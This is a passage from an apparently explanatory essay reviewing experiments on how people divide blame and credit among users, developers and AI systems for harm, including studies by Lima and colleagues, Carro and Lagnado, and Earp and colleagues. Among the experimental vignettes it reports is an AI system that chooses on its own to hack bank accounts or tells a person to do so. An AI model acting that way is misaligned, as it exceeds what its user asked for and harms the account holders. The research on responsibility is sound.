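### When people blame the machine or its maker more

In other experiments, people were willing to blame the companies. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023) asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in damages in 37 cases where a machine had caused harm. Participants held both legally responsible but expected developers to pay more. People may be more willing to blame a company when the question is about money, although Nguyen and colleagues' calculator, which showed sums of money, moved few participants across a threshold.

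*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed developers more when a decision seemed unfair and blamed users more when it seemed harmful, but neither made much difference to how much they blamed the machine. That depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame at all. Those who thought it could blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved. Explanations from the AI system didn't reduce blame for anyone. When an explanation revealed discrimination by race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine.

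These results suggest that a juror's general beliefs about machines matter. The facts matter too. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, four times as many answers blamed the AI for leaking the novel as for the diet.

Of the 2026 experiments, those in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* vary the user's instructions most directly. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had asked it to hack the accounts, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for a way to make money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal. These results fit the idea that responsibility follows specific intention, but users who had asked for nothing illegal still received a lot of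 blame.

Participants also judged humans more harshly than machines in the same role. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed, they rated the person 87 and the AI 57. They may have thought that a person, unlike a machine, could have refused.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. Ratings of the user fell when the developer appeared, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants blamed a developer who never ran the tests about as much as one who ran them and released the system anyway. If real jurors agree, a company would gain little by avoiding tests to stay ignorant. The two versions also differed in what the user had asked for, which weakens the comparison.

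When the researchers described the AI in more detail, as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the innocent user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Lawyers could exploit this by choosing how many companies and components to name, much as an expert can change a causal share by choosing which contributors to count.

In the experiments on driving and on hacking, people mostly blamed whichever party made the wrong choice, whether a person or a machine. When both chose wrongly, people tended to blame the person more. The experiments disagree about whether another human reduces the blame on the machine, since human drivers did but the developer did not. Older studies also conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite some in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and one in which people blamed a robot less than a person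 or a company for the same decision.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask about blame. When participants rate each party on a separate scale, they can blame everyone heavily. On a verdict form, the shares must add up to 100%, so blame taken off one party must go to another. Ratings of 74 for an AI and 50 for its user therefore can't be converted into shares of a damages award.

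### Less credit, but no less blame

A user who publishes an AI's text may receive most of the blame if it does harm and little credit if it does good. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that this is often justified. A person can deserve blame just for being careless, and using a chatbot doesn't make someone less careless. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, and a chatbot can leave its user little to contribute. They warn of "achievement gaps," in which useful work gets done but nobody can claim it as an achievement.

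In 2023, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ran a study with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, published as *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024). They described a blogger named Robin who skimmed a post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin had written it without AI, with a standard chatbot, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing.

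Using a standard chatbot reduced Robin's credit for the useful post by 19 points out of 100 in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. It raised the blame for the harmful post by 11 points in Britain and did not significantly change it in the United States or China. There is no comparison with unaided writing for Singapore because of a programming error. When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, Robin got about as much credit as for writing the post unaided.

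Participants everywhere gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, even when Robin had used no AI, so that gap isn't evidence of an effect of AI. Earp and colleagues also caution that credit and blame ratings may not be comparable. The drop in credit without a drop in blame is better evidence, but it concerns a particular kind of user, one who published text without checking it. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

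The argument is much weaker for someone who privately asks a chatbot a question and follows the answer, as the man with the bromide did. He passed nothing on to others, so if he was careless, it was in trusting the answer, and the company had invited him to ask.

The asymmetry has influenced work on authorship. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) warns that people who create with AI may end up "losing on both sides," taking full responsibility while sharing the credit with the system. But the experiment with Robin measured only how people judged the user, not the chatbot's developer, so it can't show whether blaming Robin reduced the blame they placed on the developer.

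Responsibility is harder to judge for people who write chatbot characters for others to use, because they publish instructions and never see most of the resulting text. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of romantic role-play on Character.AI, identifies a gap in research on how these creators see their own responsibility in relation to the platform and other users. An experiment could describe one harmful conversation and vary only whether the character's author, the user or the company's model introduced the dangerous idea. It would need to list the author and the company separately, since a jury would have to decide between them.
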